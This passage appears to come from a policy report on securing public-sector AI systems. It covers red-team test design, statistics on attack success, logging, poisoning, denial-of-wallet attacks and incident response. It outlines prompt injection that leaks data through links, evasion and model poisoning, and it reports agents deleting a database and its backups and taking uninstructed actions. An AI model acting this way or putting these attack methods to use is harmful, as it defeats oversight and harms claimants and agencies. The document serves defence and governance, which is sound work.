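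Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or name prompt injection, though its description of evasion as inputs designed to make a model err seems to cover prompt injection. The provider must meet these requirements, and a public body can be the provider if it develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets or loses essential benefits, so a European version of the fraud score could well qualify.

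The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave many systems already in use by public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

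| Document | Status in late 2026 | Binding on public bodies? |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 and its baselines | Final | Yes for US federal agencies, though national security systems have their own rules |
| NIST overlays | Outline of one volume | No |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Preliminary draft | No |
| AI 100-2 taxonomy | Final, with a draft successor | No |
| UK code of practice | Final | No |
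| ETSI EN 304 223 | Final | Only where a law or contract requires it |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | In force, not yet applied | Yes from December 2027, for providers of listed high-risk systems |

An American official who signs an authorisation to operate (ATO) this year must follow a general catalogue of security controls, but all the guidance specific to machine learning models is optional. An agency can make parts of this guidance mandatory for its own systems by writing them into the systems' security plans.

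### Planning the test

A test result means little without a description of the attacker. If a report says "The assistant resisted 98 per cent of attacks", those attacks could have come from amateurs or from a foreign intelligence service. Before testing starts, the agency should write down what the attacker wants, what access and knowledge they have, how much they can spend and what counts as success. Here is how it might do that for the fraud score and for a staff assistant that can read and send email from a caseworker's mailbox.

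| | Fraud score | Staff assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Get a false claim paid | Get a confidential letter out of the mailbox |
| Access | The claim form and the agency's decision letters | The caseworker's email address |
| Knowledge | What a former contractor might remember of the weights | The name of the product |
| Budget | 16 stolen identities and six months | 100 emails over two weeks |
| Success | The system releases the payment | Marked text from a dummy letter reaches the tester |

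Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, but with permission. Testers should do this on a copy of the system with invented records. They can then work through six months of claims in an afternoon, because a program can send the decision letters immediately. If the copy's filters, permissions or model version differ from the live system's, the results may not apply to the live system.

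The copy should include everything around the model, because the official needs to know whether the whole system would let information out. Testing the model alone can overstate the risk, for instance when the model obeys a hidden instruction to send a letter but the mail server blocks unknown recipients. It can also understate the risk, because a model that refuses to send anything might still leak the letter's contents by putting them into a web address that the email program opens automatically.

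Testers should also run the same attacks with the defences turned off. If 100 malicious emails fail against both the protected and unprotected assistant, the attacks were weak and the test provides no evidence about the defences. Testers should run ordinary work through the system too, because an assistant that refuses every request would get a perfect security score.

For a linear score, the agency can calculate how far an applicant could lower the total within given limits, so it doesn't need to estimate this by sampling. The testers' time is better spent checking whether those limits are realistic, for example whether someone with a few hundred dollars can get a year-old bank account or a payslip that matches an employer's report.

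### Letting the attackers adapt

Testing a system against a fixed list of attacks measures only its resistance to those attacks, so good results can be misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed that attackers who adapted their methods to each defence got past most of the published language model defences that the researchers tried, including some that had done very well in their developers' own tests.

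Research on image classifiers had already produced a similar result. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences, even though the developers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers. Developers may find it hard to mount a determined attack on their own work. A vendor's claim to have used adaptive attacks is therefore weaker evidence than a test by people who did not build the defence and want to break it.

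Later experiments by Ma and colleagues partly counter the pessimistic finding. The filter PIGuard did much worse against adapted attacks than against fixed ones, but CaMeL and Progent, which restrict what an agent can do, still stopped most of the adapted attacks. This suggests that restricting an agent holds up better against adaptive attackers than trying to recognise malicious text.

The success rates published from such experiments should not be read as forecasts for a particular agency, because researchers may get thousands of attempts, immediate feedback and full knowledge of the defence, while a stranger who emails a caseworker gets none of these. This difference does not justify going back to fixed lists. If the agency uses a commercial assistant, an attacker can buy the same product, practise on it for a month and send the caseworker only the email that works. Tests should allow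 the attacker the time and attempts needed for that practice.

The agency should repeat the test after every change to the model or to its instructions, tools or data sources. For the monthly run of 200 test letters, it helps to compare results letter by letter. Suppose the old model obeyed 4 letters, and the new one obeys the same 4 plus 5 others. If the update had made no difference, each of the five changes would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all five being for the worse would have been 1 in 32. The agency therefore has good reason to think the new model is worse, even though the overall rate rose only from 2 to 4.5 per cent.

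A fixed set of letters can detect change, but it gradually becomes a less useful measure of security because developers train new models on known attacks. The agency should add new attacks to the set and have people attack the system again when the model changes substantially.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers try 100 independent attacks on the assistant and all of them fail. If each attack had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes would be

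(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If the success rate is p, the chance that 100 independent tests are all clean is (1 − p)^100. This equals 5 per cent when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 2.95 per cent. The official can therefore rule out a success rate above about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but can't rule out a lower one. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests is simpler and gives nearly the same answer.

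Even a 3 per cent rate matters if the attacker can try repeatedly. An attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, by the same arithmetic as for random audits. The table combines this calculation with the limits that clean tests can set.

| Tests with no success | Highest rate still plausible | Chance that 100 real attempts succeed at least once at that rate |
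|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Almost certain |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

If the testers make as many attempts as the attacker will and all of them fail, the attacker's chance of breaking in could still be 95 per cent. To get that chance below 10 per cent, the agency needs about 28 clean tests for every attempt it expects. A program can generate thousands of emails to test an assistant at little cost, but 3,000 tests of a face check that needs a person in a mask would be impractical for most agencies.

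When some attacks succeed, the official should ask for the plausible range of the true success rate as well as the measured rate. The 4 successes in 200 letters give a measured rate of 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 per cent.

All of these figures assume that attempts are independent, which is often false. Suppose testers write 100 emails by wording each of 5 tricks in 20 different ways. If the wording does not affect whether the model sees through a trick, they have in effect run only 5 tests, and 5 clean tests rule out only rates above 45 per cent. A test report should therefore count distinct methods as well as attempts.

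An attacker's attempts may also not be independent of one another, which can make the overall chance of success lower or higher. If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, sending one failed email 100 times achieves no more than sending it once. If the attacker learns from each failure, the chance of success over 100 attempts could be well above 63 per cent. Once a wording works, it will probably work again, and the attacker can sell it to other people. If staff notice the attempts and block the sender after 10, a 1 per cent chance per attempt adds up to less than 10 per cent, provided the attacker cannot open another account.

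The most serious limitation is that testers can generalise their results only to attacks of the same sort as those they tried. Even 3,000 clean tests don't show that a system can withstand a method nobody on the team thought of. I would therefore trust a system with tight permissions and 100 clean tests over one with broad permissions and 3,000.

### Making the decision

An authorising official doesn't need to understand how the model works in detail, but should be able to get the following before signing:

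- a one-page description of who can supply inputs, what the system can read and what it can change;
- the assessor's findings on the controls, including those added for the model, such as limits on queries and on who can alter training data;
- a test report that gives the attacker's aim, access and budget, the exact model version, the number of methods and attempts, the successes, and the results with the defences off;
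- the most damaging attack that worked, described in enough detail for the official to picture it happening;
- the results on ordinary work, including honest people whom the system wrongly stopped;
- a list of known weaknesses, with a person and a date for each;
- evidence that staff have switched the system off and carried on without it.

If the vendor refuses to allow testing, the official has to assume that a determined attacker would succeed, and ask whether the agency could tolerate the consequences. The agency should have settled test access in the contract long before this stage.

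The amount of evidence required for authorisation should depend on the system. A pothole detector might need an hour's discussion and no red team. If every tool has to go through the same months-long process, staff will find ways around it, and the agency will know less about which tools they use.

An official can also approve a system on conditions. The approval might cover one model version and a fixed list of tools and data sources, and lapse if any of them changes before the agency has repeated the tests. It might limit the assistant to 20 caseworkers for three months, require a monthly run of the test letters, and set an attack success rate above which the system is switched off automatically. An end date means somebody has to review the evidence again. Each condition needs a named person to check it and report on it, because a condition that nobody checks offers little protection.

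The official who signs accepts the remaining risk for the agency. A contractor cannot do this, and a vendor's FedRAMP authorization does not replace the agency's own acceptance. For a high-impact use, the separate acceptance of AI risk that OMB requires may come from a different official. Both officials should see the same test report. Otherwise the security official may assume that the program office has considered wrongly held payments, while the program office leaves evasion to the security official. A wrong fraud score could leave a claimant unable to pay rent, and neither official would bear that harm, which is a reason to put the likely harm to claimants in writing next to the signature.

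An official should refuse to authorise a system if one successful attack would cause serious, irreversible harm and only the model's good behaviour would prevent it. The staff assistant with permission to send email is one such system. Even if it passes 1,000 tests without a failure, an attacker who sends 100 emails could have a 26 per cent chance of getting a confidential letter out, and thousands more tests would not measure the risk from new attack methods. The official should also refuse if nobody owns the system, if the agency can't tell which model version it is running, or if the agency can't do the work with the system off.

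A refusal does not have to end the project. The official can deny the assistant permission to send email and approve a version that only drafts replies, with outside links and images blocked. The agency can make that change in a day.

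## Watching the system in use and responding to incidents

Tests before authorisation cover only one version of a system and the attacks the testers thought of. Once the system is in use, the agency has to notice when something goes wrong, stop it and correct the decisions it affected. To do this, the agency needs records that an ordinary server does not keep.

### What to log

A server log records who connected, when, from which address and whether an error occurred. If a hidden instruction in a letter makes an assistant report that a caseworker has already verified a claimant's income, the log shows a normal login and request. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that ordinary monitoring may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents.

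| Record | Example from a staff assistant | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The claimant's letter and the caseworker's request | What the attacker sent |
| Retrieved documents | The page of benefit rules, with its version | Whether the assistant read an altered page |
| Model version | The model, the operator's instructions and the settings | Whether an update changed the behaviour |
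| Output | The full summary (for the fraud score, the exact score and threshold) | What the caseworker saw |
| Tool calls | Every search and email, including blocked attempts | What the assistant did or tried to do |
| Approvals and overrides | Who approved or rejected an action, and after how many seconds | Whether a person really checked it |

The log needs the full output because a language model may give a different answer the next time, so staff cannot count on reproducing the incident. Records that the assistant did not write also help, such as a mail server's log of each email the assistant sends. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga advises treating an agent's account of its own actions as a claim rather than as evidence.

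Two incidents suggest how long agencies should keep logs. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days. An agency that deletes its logs after 60 days would no longer have had the logs from when either incident happened.

### Privacy and public-records duties

A log of staff prompts holds a second copy of any case files pasted into the assistant, and IT staff who have no right to open a case may be able to read it. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and it has no general exemption for text that staff typed into an assistant. If a journalist asks for a month of prompts, the agency could have to redact thousands of claimants' letters. The log may also contain successful attacks, which the agency would not want to publish. Exemptions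 protect personal privacy and some law-enforcement methods, but the agency has to apply them line by line.

Federal law forbids the agency to destroy records before an approved retention period ends, so it cannot solve the problem by deleting everything quickly. The Privacy Act also gives people a right, with exceptions, to see records that an agency retrieves by their name. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends working out before an incident how to reconcile retention schedules, privacy duties and the need for evidence.

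An agency can keep two logs. The first holds times, model versions, scores, tool calls, approvals and the reference numbers of claims and documents, and the agency keeps it for at least as long as people can appeal. The second holds the full text. Only a few investigators can open it, and the agency deletes it sooner unless an incident or a legal request requires the agency to keep it. The second log is hardly necessary for the fraud score because the claims database already holds the twenty facts, so the first log only has to identify which version of the claim the model scored.

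### Telling an attack from drift

Drift is a change in a model's results caused by a change in the world or the data, rather than by an attacker. Suppose one of the benefits agency's 50 offices receives 1,000 claims a month. Normally the fraud score lets 900 through for payment and sends 100 to investigators. In October it lets 940 through, so the approval rate rises from 90 to 94 per cent.

If each claim independently has a 90 per cent chance of approval, the monthly number of approvals has a standard deviation of

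√(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 9.5

The increase of 40 is about 4.2 standard deviations, far too large to be plausibly due to chance. The agency should not set its alarm much below three standard deviations, because an alarm at two would go off by chance in two or three offices every month, while one at three would do so about twice a year across all 50. Real offices vary more than the formula implies because claims often arrive in related batches, so the agency should preferably use the spread of each office's own past months.

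The calculation shows that something has changed, but not what.

| Explanation | What the agency would probably see |
|---|---|
| A local factory closes | More claims than usual, from one real employer, with low scores of all sizes |
| A clerk records a fact differently | The shift starts on one day and affects only the forms that this clerk handles |
| The model or the form changes | Other offices shift too, or a fixed set of old claims gets new scores |
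| Evasion | Claims cluster just below the threshold and share phones, devices or bank accounts |
| Poisoning | The shift starts with a retrained model, and the previous model scores the same claims higher |

In this example, the number of claims is normal, the other offices have not changed, and the old claims get the same scores as before. But 48 claims score between 0.75 and 0.80, where the office usually has 12, and 30 of them came from four phones. This looks like a fraud ring that knows roughly where the threshold is. The agency could lower the threshold to 0.75 for this office while it investigates, which would send investigators 108 claims, close to their usual 100. About a dozen of the extra claims are probably honest, so the agency should not hold those payments longer than a quick check takes.

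A more careful ring could spread its 36 extra claims over all 50 offices. Nationally, the agency would see 636 claims just below the threshold instead of 600, an increase that could easily be chance. The approval rate would not reveal the ring, but the shared phones still would, and random audits might.

Saul (2026), who runs Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, advises organisations to write down in advance what drift looks like in each system and where an attack could hide behind normal behaviour. For the fraud score, this could be a page listing each office's usual monthly range and the known seasonal changes. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, classes drift and user error as unintentional failures, and poisoning and backdoors as intentional ones. This distinction matters less in the first hour of an incident, because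 a family whose payment has wrongly stopped needs the same help in either case.

### Attacks on capacity and budgets

Some attackers only want to make a service unavailable or expensive. On 22 October 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, CISA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience*. Vendors usually charge for language models by the token. Hale (2026), in *How to Manage SI Tokens*, explains that the bill depends on the length of prompts and answers and on the context the model receives. The bill is therefore harder to predict than the price of a licence.

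A denial-of-wallet attack runs up the agency's bill for using a model. Suppose a vendor charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. An ordinary question to a public chatbot uses 2,000 input tokens, including the passages it retrieves, and 300 output tokens, so it costs 0.7 cents. An attacker's program submits 100,000 tokens and asks for a 5,000-token answer, which costs 25 cents. If it does this 20,000 times a day, the agency pays $5,000 a day. With limits of 4,000 input and 500 output tokens, the same number of requests would cost at most $260.

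A denial-of-tokens attack uses up the agency's quota or triggers the vendor's rate limits, so legitimate users get no answers. An attack that runs up the agency's bill can have the same effect if there is a spending cap, because the chatbot stops once it reaches the cap. The agency should therefore give the public chatbot a separate quota from the one caseworkers use.

Agents can use tokens quickly even without an attack, because they often reread earlier material at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens and the agent rereads everything so far, 20 steps use 210,000 input tokens instead of 20,000. A hidden instruction that sends an agent into a loop could use far more, so each task needs a limit on steps.

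The allied agencies recommend dividing token capacity into three tiers. According to ExecutiveGov, the top tier covers cyber defence and incident response and has reserved capacity, which the agencies acknowledge costs extra. The middle tier is monitored and covers core functions such as compliance and policy analysis. The bottom tier covers routine work such as drafting emails, which an organisation can slow down when demand peaks. Hale describes the tiers more broadly as mission-critical, operational and productivity uses. Under that description, a benefits agency could put urgent payments in the top tier, which seems right if families would otherwise be unable to pay rent.

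They also suggest sending token counts to the agency's security monitoring software, because an unusual spike may mean that someone is extracting data. This could reveal the theft of thousands of records, but stealing a single letter would use too few tokens to stand out.

The fraud score uses no tokens, but attackers can overwhelm the investigators who check high-scoring claims. If a fraud ring files 300 crude claims that all score above 0.8, an office that can check 100 a month falls behind. If the agency automatically releases payments after a fixed time, it might then pay the ring for claims nobody has examined.

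### A fallback that staff can run

The allied guidance tells operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual fallbacks ready in case AI services become unavailable. An agency that pays benefits has as much reason to keep them.

The fallback plan has to account for staff time. If an assistant summarises 400 letters a day and a person takes six minutes to read each one, replacing the assistant takes 40 hours of staff time a day. If staff can spare only 10 hours, they can read 100 letters, so managers must decide in advance how to find the most urgent ones. A mailroom clerk could pull out letters that mention eviction or a stopped payment. Without the fraud score, investigators could choose claims at random and by a few written rules.

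Moving the work to another vendor also keeps a service running, and the allied agencies recommend spreading work across several providers. But a second assistant that searches the same altered folder of rules will give the same wrong income limit. Eurasia Review's *When Digital Trust Fails, Society Still Has To Function*, an opinion article, argues that fallbacks should depend on separately held records or human procedures, not on copies of the compromised source. A dated, printed copy of the benefit rules would be enough for many offices.

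### Who may pull the plug

Outside attackers now use AI agents to break into ordinary networks, which leaves defenders less time. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) covers tools such as ARTEX that use language models to automate stages of an attack. CISA has responded to numerous incidents involving these tools at federal civilian agencies, at state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and at critical infrastructure organisations. It found that the tools use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but faster and against more targets.

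Much of the advice is conventional, such as patching and limiting what can be reached from the internet. CISA also wants agencies to move logs to a separate platform that attackers cannot alter, watch for bursts of activity and disabled security tools, and practise collecting evidence. To speed up containment, agencies should name the people who may take tested actions that managers have approved in advance. This helps because an alert can arrive in seconds but the decision to take a system offline can still take an hour, according to Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026).

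Approving responses in advance also makes sense for attacks on an agency's own models, although CISA did not write the alert for such attacks. The benefits agency might approve these actions.

| Signal | Approved action | Who may take it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant tries to email an unknown address | Remove its permission to send email | Any security officer on duty |
| The assistant opens ten times its usual number of files in an hour | Revoke its credentials and stop every copy | Any security officer on duty |
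| Fraud scores cluster below the threshold in one office | Lower the threshold there for a week | Head of claims integrity or the deputy |
| Chatbot spending reaches three times the daily norm | Shorten the permitted questions, then show fixed help pages instead | Manager of the website |

Each response to an incident is limited to what is needed to contain it. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations may shut down too much if they cannot see the extent of an AI incident. People will also hesitate to act if they expect a false alarm to shut down the whole service.

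### The response, step by step

Suppose a fraud ring filed 280 small, clean claims naming one employer during 2025. The agency retrained its fraud-scoring model on them in January 2026, and in March the ring began filing large claims naming the same employer. An analyst noticed in June.

The duty manager first switches new claims to the fallback. The equivalent step for an assistant is removing its permissions. Disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent, because its credentials may still work in other services, so the agency has to revoke those credentials.

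Staff then copy the model, its settings, the training data and the logs before anyone repairs anything. A technician who reinstalls the model immediately could destroy the only evidence of what went wrong. If a vendor hosts the model, the agency has to ask the vendor to preserve them, and may not be able to insist unless the contract gives it that right.

The agency then searches for affected decisions. At about 50,000 claims a month across the 50 offices, the January model scored roughly 250,000 claims before the fallback began. The agency finds them all in its logs and scores them again with the previous model, from January 2025, which was not trained on the ring's claims. Suppose the outcome changes for 500 claims: 430 that the agency paid but would have held under the older model, and 70 that it held but would have paid. An investigator has to review each of the 500 because the older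 model is sometimes wrong and some of the differences are ordinary effects of retraining. The 70 held claims come first because those people may be missing rent payments.

When an assistant has given caseworkers false summaries, staff have to find every decision in which a caseworker used an affected summary, then read the original letters, because rescoring does not work. Without logs that link summaries to cases, they may have to reread everything from the period, or may be unable to say who was affected, as the VA was with its clinical notes.

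The agency also has to restore a known-good version of the model, but its backups may contain the poisoned one. If it keeps nightly backups for 90 days, every backup it has in June contains the poisoned January model. The hash of each backup will match, but this only shows that the file has not changed since it was saved. Going back to the January 2025 model solves the immediate problem, but the 280 tainted claims are still in the database and would poison the model again at the next retraining. The agency has to find the first tainted record, use a model trained before it arrived, and remove or relabel the tainted records. It must make the same correction in backups of the database or repeat it after any restoration. An older model may also miss newer kinds of fraud, so investigators should check more claims at random while it is in use.

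AI agents can delete backups along with the data they protect. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May 2026 an agent at the software company PocketOS deleted a production database and its backups after running into mismatched credentials. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands. Agencies should keep at least one backup where no agent can reach it.

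After relabelling the ring's claims as fraud, the agency retrains the model and tests it on the ring's large claims from the spring. If the claims still pass, the repair has failed. An official also has to accept the remaining risk again, because the earlier authorization covered the model before it was retrained.

Finally, the agency notifies people and reopens their cases. A letter to someone whose payment it wrongly held should give the dates, explain what went wrong, and state how much the agency owes and when it will pay. The agency should not wait for an appeal, because the person may have believed the decision was sound and missed the deadline. It also has to withdraw any fraud warning it sent other agencies about the person, and notify people whose stolen identities the ring used.

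Repairing the harm a system has done to people can be a much bigger job than fixing the model. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud through its automated unemployment system, though no one had attacked it. The state did not agree until 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a claim by people whose money it had seized.

### Ten practices for agents that exceed their instructions

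On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling what they call "control incidents" while an organisation trains or tests AI agents. In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. The National Law Review describes the ten practices.

| Stage | Practice | Main content |
|---|---|---|
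| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Minimal access, single-use machines, a strict list of permitted network addresses, and a fast way to stop an agent |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff | Drills, severity scores, outside auditors, and a risk assessment before work starts |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, its software, the machine and the network, and plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits |
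| Detect | 4. Protecting the monitors | Keep agents away from logs, and attack the monitors in tests |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keep model weights, environments and logs, including rejected actions |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the agent automatically, pause similar ones and revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Rebuild from verified files, and replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it |
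| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, and share the timeline |
| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal duties, then volunteer details to NIST and the NSA |
| Report | 10. The public | Share details where appropriate |

The voluntary incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they can also apply to organisations that use them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as singling out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. Few public agencies run such agents, but the practices on evidence, shutdown and replay are useful for any agent.

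The definition of a control incident excludes the attack an agency's assistant is most likely to face. If an agent follows an instruction hidden in a letter, or acts on a backdoor, the action counts as instructed, and the agency would have to treat it as an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

The Mitiga executive writes in TechRadar that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and that about half reached an outside party. Those affected included Australia's Medicare portal and US State Department forms. He also criticises the document for offering these victims little help and for omitting the identity records, such as access tokens, that would show what an agent did in their systems. The eighth practice does ask developers to notify victims, but it is voluntary and gives victims no procedure of their own. Any agency could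 be affected even if it doesn't own an agent, so it should publish a contact address for security reports and have somebody check it every day.

### Whom to tell

A US federal agency reports cybersecurity incidents to CISA, whose guidelines have long called for civilian agencies to do so within an hour of identifying one. The agency must also notify Congress within seven days of concluding that a major incident has occurred. If personal data has leaked, the agency's privacy officials decide whether and how to tell the people affected. The agency refers suspected fraud to the inspector general. The official writing the incident response plan should check the current deadlines and list each contact's telephone number beside them.

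The legal definition of an incident covers events that jeopardise information or an information system without lawful authority, as well as violations of security policy. A prompt injection that causes an assistant to leak a letter meets this definition. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, also includes attacks on AI systems in the working definition that NIST shares with CISA.

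Other cases are harder to classify. A claimant who opens a bank account early to lower his score has used the form as the agency intended. Investigators would report him for fraud, and CISA might never learn that the model was vulnerable. A fault in the form that wrongly holds 500 payments could harm the public more than a leaked letter, but it involves no attacker and perhaps no breach of security, so the cybersecurity rules may not require any report.

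NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice of the workshop report, also lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

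European rules cover more of these cases, including incidents that involve no attacker. A public body generally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the data protection authority. Once the high-risk rules of the EU AI Act apply, the provider of a high-risk system will also generally have 15 days to report serious incidents, including breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights.

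Until American rules cover such incidents, an agency can set its own threshold for reporting them. For example, it could require a report to the chief AI officer, the security chief and the inspector general whenever a model may have wrongly affected more than 50 people, whatever the cause. The three officials can then decide which outside bodies to notify, while the claims staff start paying what the agency owes.

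## How risk differs between national, state and local government

A town of 20,000 can buy much the same AI assistant as a national ministry, and attackers can try the same methods on both. The two differ in how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage a successful one does. Few public bodies have a chief AI officer, a security chief and an inspector general to notify. In a town that size, one person may choose the software, reset the passwords and respond when something breaks.

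### Four settings compared

The table describes typical government bodies in the United States. A large city often has more in common with a state than with a small town.

| | Defence and intelligence | National civilian agencies | States or provinces | Local bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely attackers | Foreign intelligence services, insiders | Foreign states, fraud rings, applicants | Fraud rings, ransomware gangs, applicants | Ransomware gangs, local fraudsters |
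| Data held | Military plans, intelligence sources | Tax and benefit records for the whole country | Benefit, health, court and driving records | Housing, police, school and utility records |
| Typical systems | Image analysis, translation, planning | Fraud scores, face checks, assistants | Fraud scores, licence-photo matching, chatbots | Office assistants, number-plate readers |
| Harm from failure | Deaths, exposed sources | Wrong decisions about millions of people | Wrong decisions about hundreds of thousands, lost federal money | Fewer people harmed, but emergency services may stop |
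| Binding rules | Rules for national security systems, NSPM-11 | Federal security law, CISA directives, M-25-21 | State law, conditions on federal data | State law, conditions on federal and state data |
| Staff and money | Most specialists, classified test sites | Uneven, with shortages at many agencies | Usually a security chief and a team | Often no full-time security employee |
| Dependence on vendors | High, with strong bargaining power | High, with standard federal terms | High, with some bargaining power | Almost total |

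The attackers at each level of government overlap more than the table suggests. CISA's November alert about automated attack tools covers incidents at every level, although MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* points out that CISA did not say how many there were. A foreign intelligence service might also break into a town's systems because the town runs a water plant or has a login to a state database.

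States and towns do not need a federal authorization to operate (ATO) for their own systems, and M-25-21 does not apply to them. Many of their strictest security rules come from federal agencies that share data with them. A state office that receives federal tax records must meet IRS requirements based on NIST's control catalogue, and a police department that uses FBI databases must follow the FBI's security policy. A town whose chatbot is not connected to such data may have no binding rules on machine learning security.

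Some states have written their own rules, with mixed results. California requires an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, and in 2025 almost 200 state bodies reported having no such systems. Yet around the end of 2020, the state's unemployment agency had stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that a contractor's screening tool marked as suspicious, and the state's Legislative Analyst later found that more than half were legitimate. An agency can leave such a tool out of the inventory by arguing that staff make the real decision, much as a federal agency can argue that a score is not a "principal basis". In New York, the state comptroller audited AI governance in 2025 and found that agencies received inadequate central guidance and oversight.

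### Why a smaller loss can be a bigger risk

Suppose a country of 50 million people has a national benefits agency with a 2 per cent chance each year of an attack that costs $50 million. A town of 20,000 has only one part-time technician and a 20 per cent chance each year of a successful attack, but that attack would cost only $300,000. These figures are invented because nobody has reliable data on either chance.

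| | National agency | One town | 1,000 such towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from one successful attack | $50 million | $300,000 | $300,000 each |
| Average yearly loss | $1 million | $60,000 | $60 million |
| Average yearly loss per resident | 2 cents | $3 | $3 |

In an average year, the towns together lose 60 times as much as the agency. The largest possible loss is at the agency, so an official who looked only at that would spend the whole budget there.

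Most of the evidence that towns' systems are easier to break into is testimony about staffing. A witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) about local governments in Tennessee that relied on part-time or shared staff to manage critical systems, including some that supported emergency services. In a 2016 survey of US local governments by Donald Norris and colleagues, more than a quarter did not know how often they were attacked. That survey is old, and governments that cannot count attacks would also report few breaches.

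The order may reverse for attacks on the model itself. A fraud ring that spends six months learning how a national agency's fraud score works can use that knowledge on thousands of claims. The same effort against a town's rent fund might yield only a few thousand dollars. A small town with its own simple fraud score may therefore be much more at risk from a stolen password than from evasion. If 1,000 towns buy the same score from one vendor, however, the ring has a reason to study it.

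### National security systems and NSPM-11

US law treats a federal system as a national security system if it involves intelligence activities, related code-making and code-breaking, command of military forces, or equipment integral to a weapon, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). Army payroll software would normally fall outside this definition, so the Defense Department runs some systems under the rules for national security systems and others under the rules for other federal systems.

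On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in these systems. It pushes agencies to adopt the newest commercial models quickly, from several vendors. It also requires assurance that the systems are:

- reliable, meaning that they perform as required under given conditions;
- robust, meaning that they keep performing in varied circumstances, including outside the conditions they were designed for;
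- steerable, meaning that people can shape their internal behaviour towards set objectives;
- controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and correct them.

The definition of robustness seems broad enough to cover evasion and prompt injection, but the memorandum sets no passing standard for either. It left the detail to a governance policy due by 3 September, and to standard testing methods and a strategy with baseline security practices, both due by 3 October. White House officials will review the last two before any publication, and the testing methods may be partly classified, so outsiders may not learn what either contains.

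Its most unusual demand is that agencies ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade a system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Four months earlier, Anthropic had refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and a judge blocked the label in March, according to NDTV's *US Cybersecurity Agency Uses Anthropic AI Model To Audit Government Software*, a syndicated Reuters report.

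A contract alone cannot fully meet this demand when the vendor hosts the model. It can forbid the vendor to switch the model off and provide for damages afterwards, but the vendor could still do it. To prevent that, the agency needs the model's weights on machines it controls. It also needs a fast way to approve repairs, because a vendor that discovers a backdoor would have to wait for permission to fix it. By comparison, GSA's clause for civilian purchases requires 30 days' notice of a new model.

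Agencies must also try to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects these policies to become contract requirements. Few states and no towns could negotiate such terms alone.

The memorandum covers more kinds of incident than the civilian rules do, because its definition of AI incident response includes unintentional loss of performance and technical malfunctions as well as attacks. A civilian agency could adopt that definition to cover errors such as the faulty form that wrongly holds 500 payments.

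### What the June order promised and delivered

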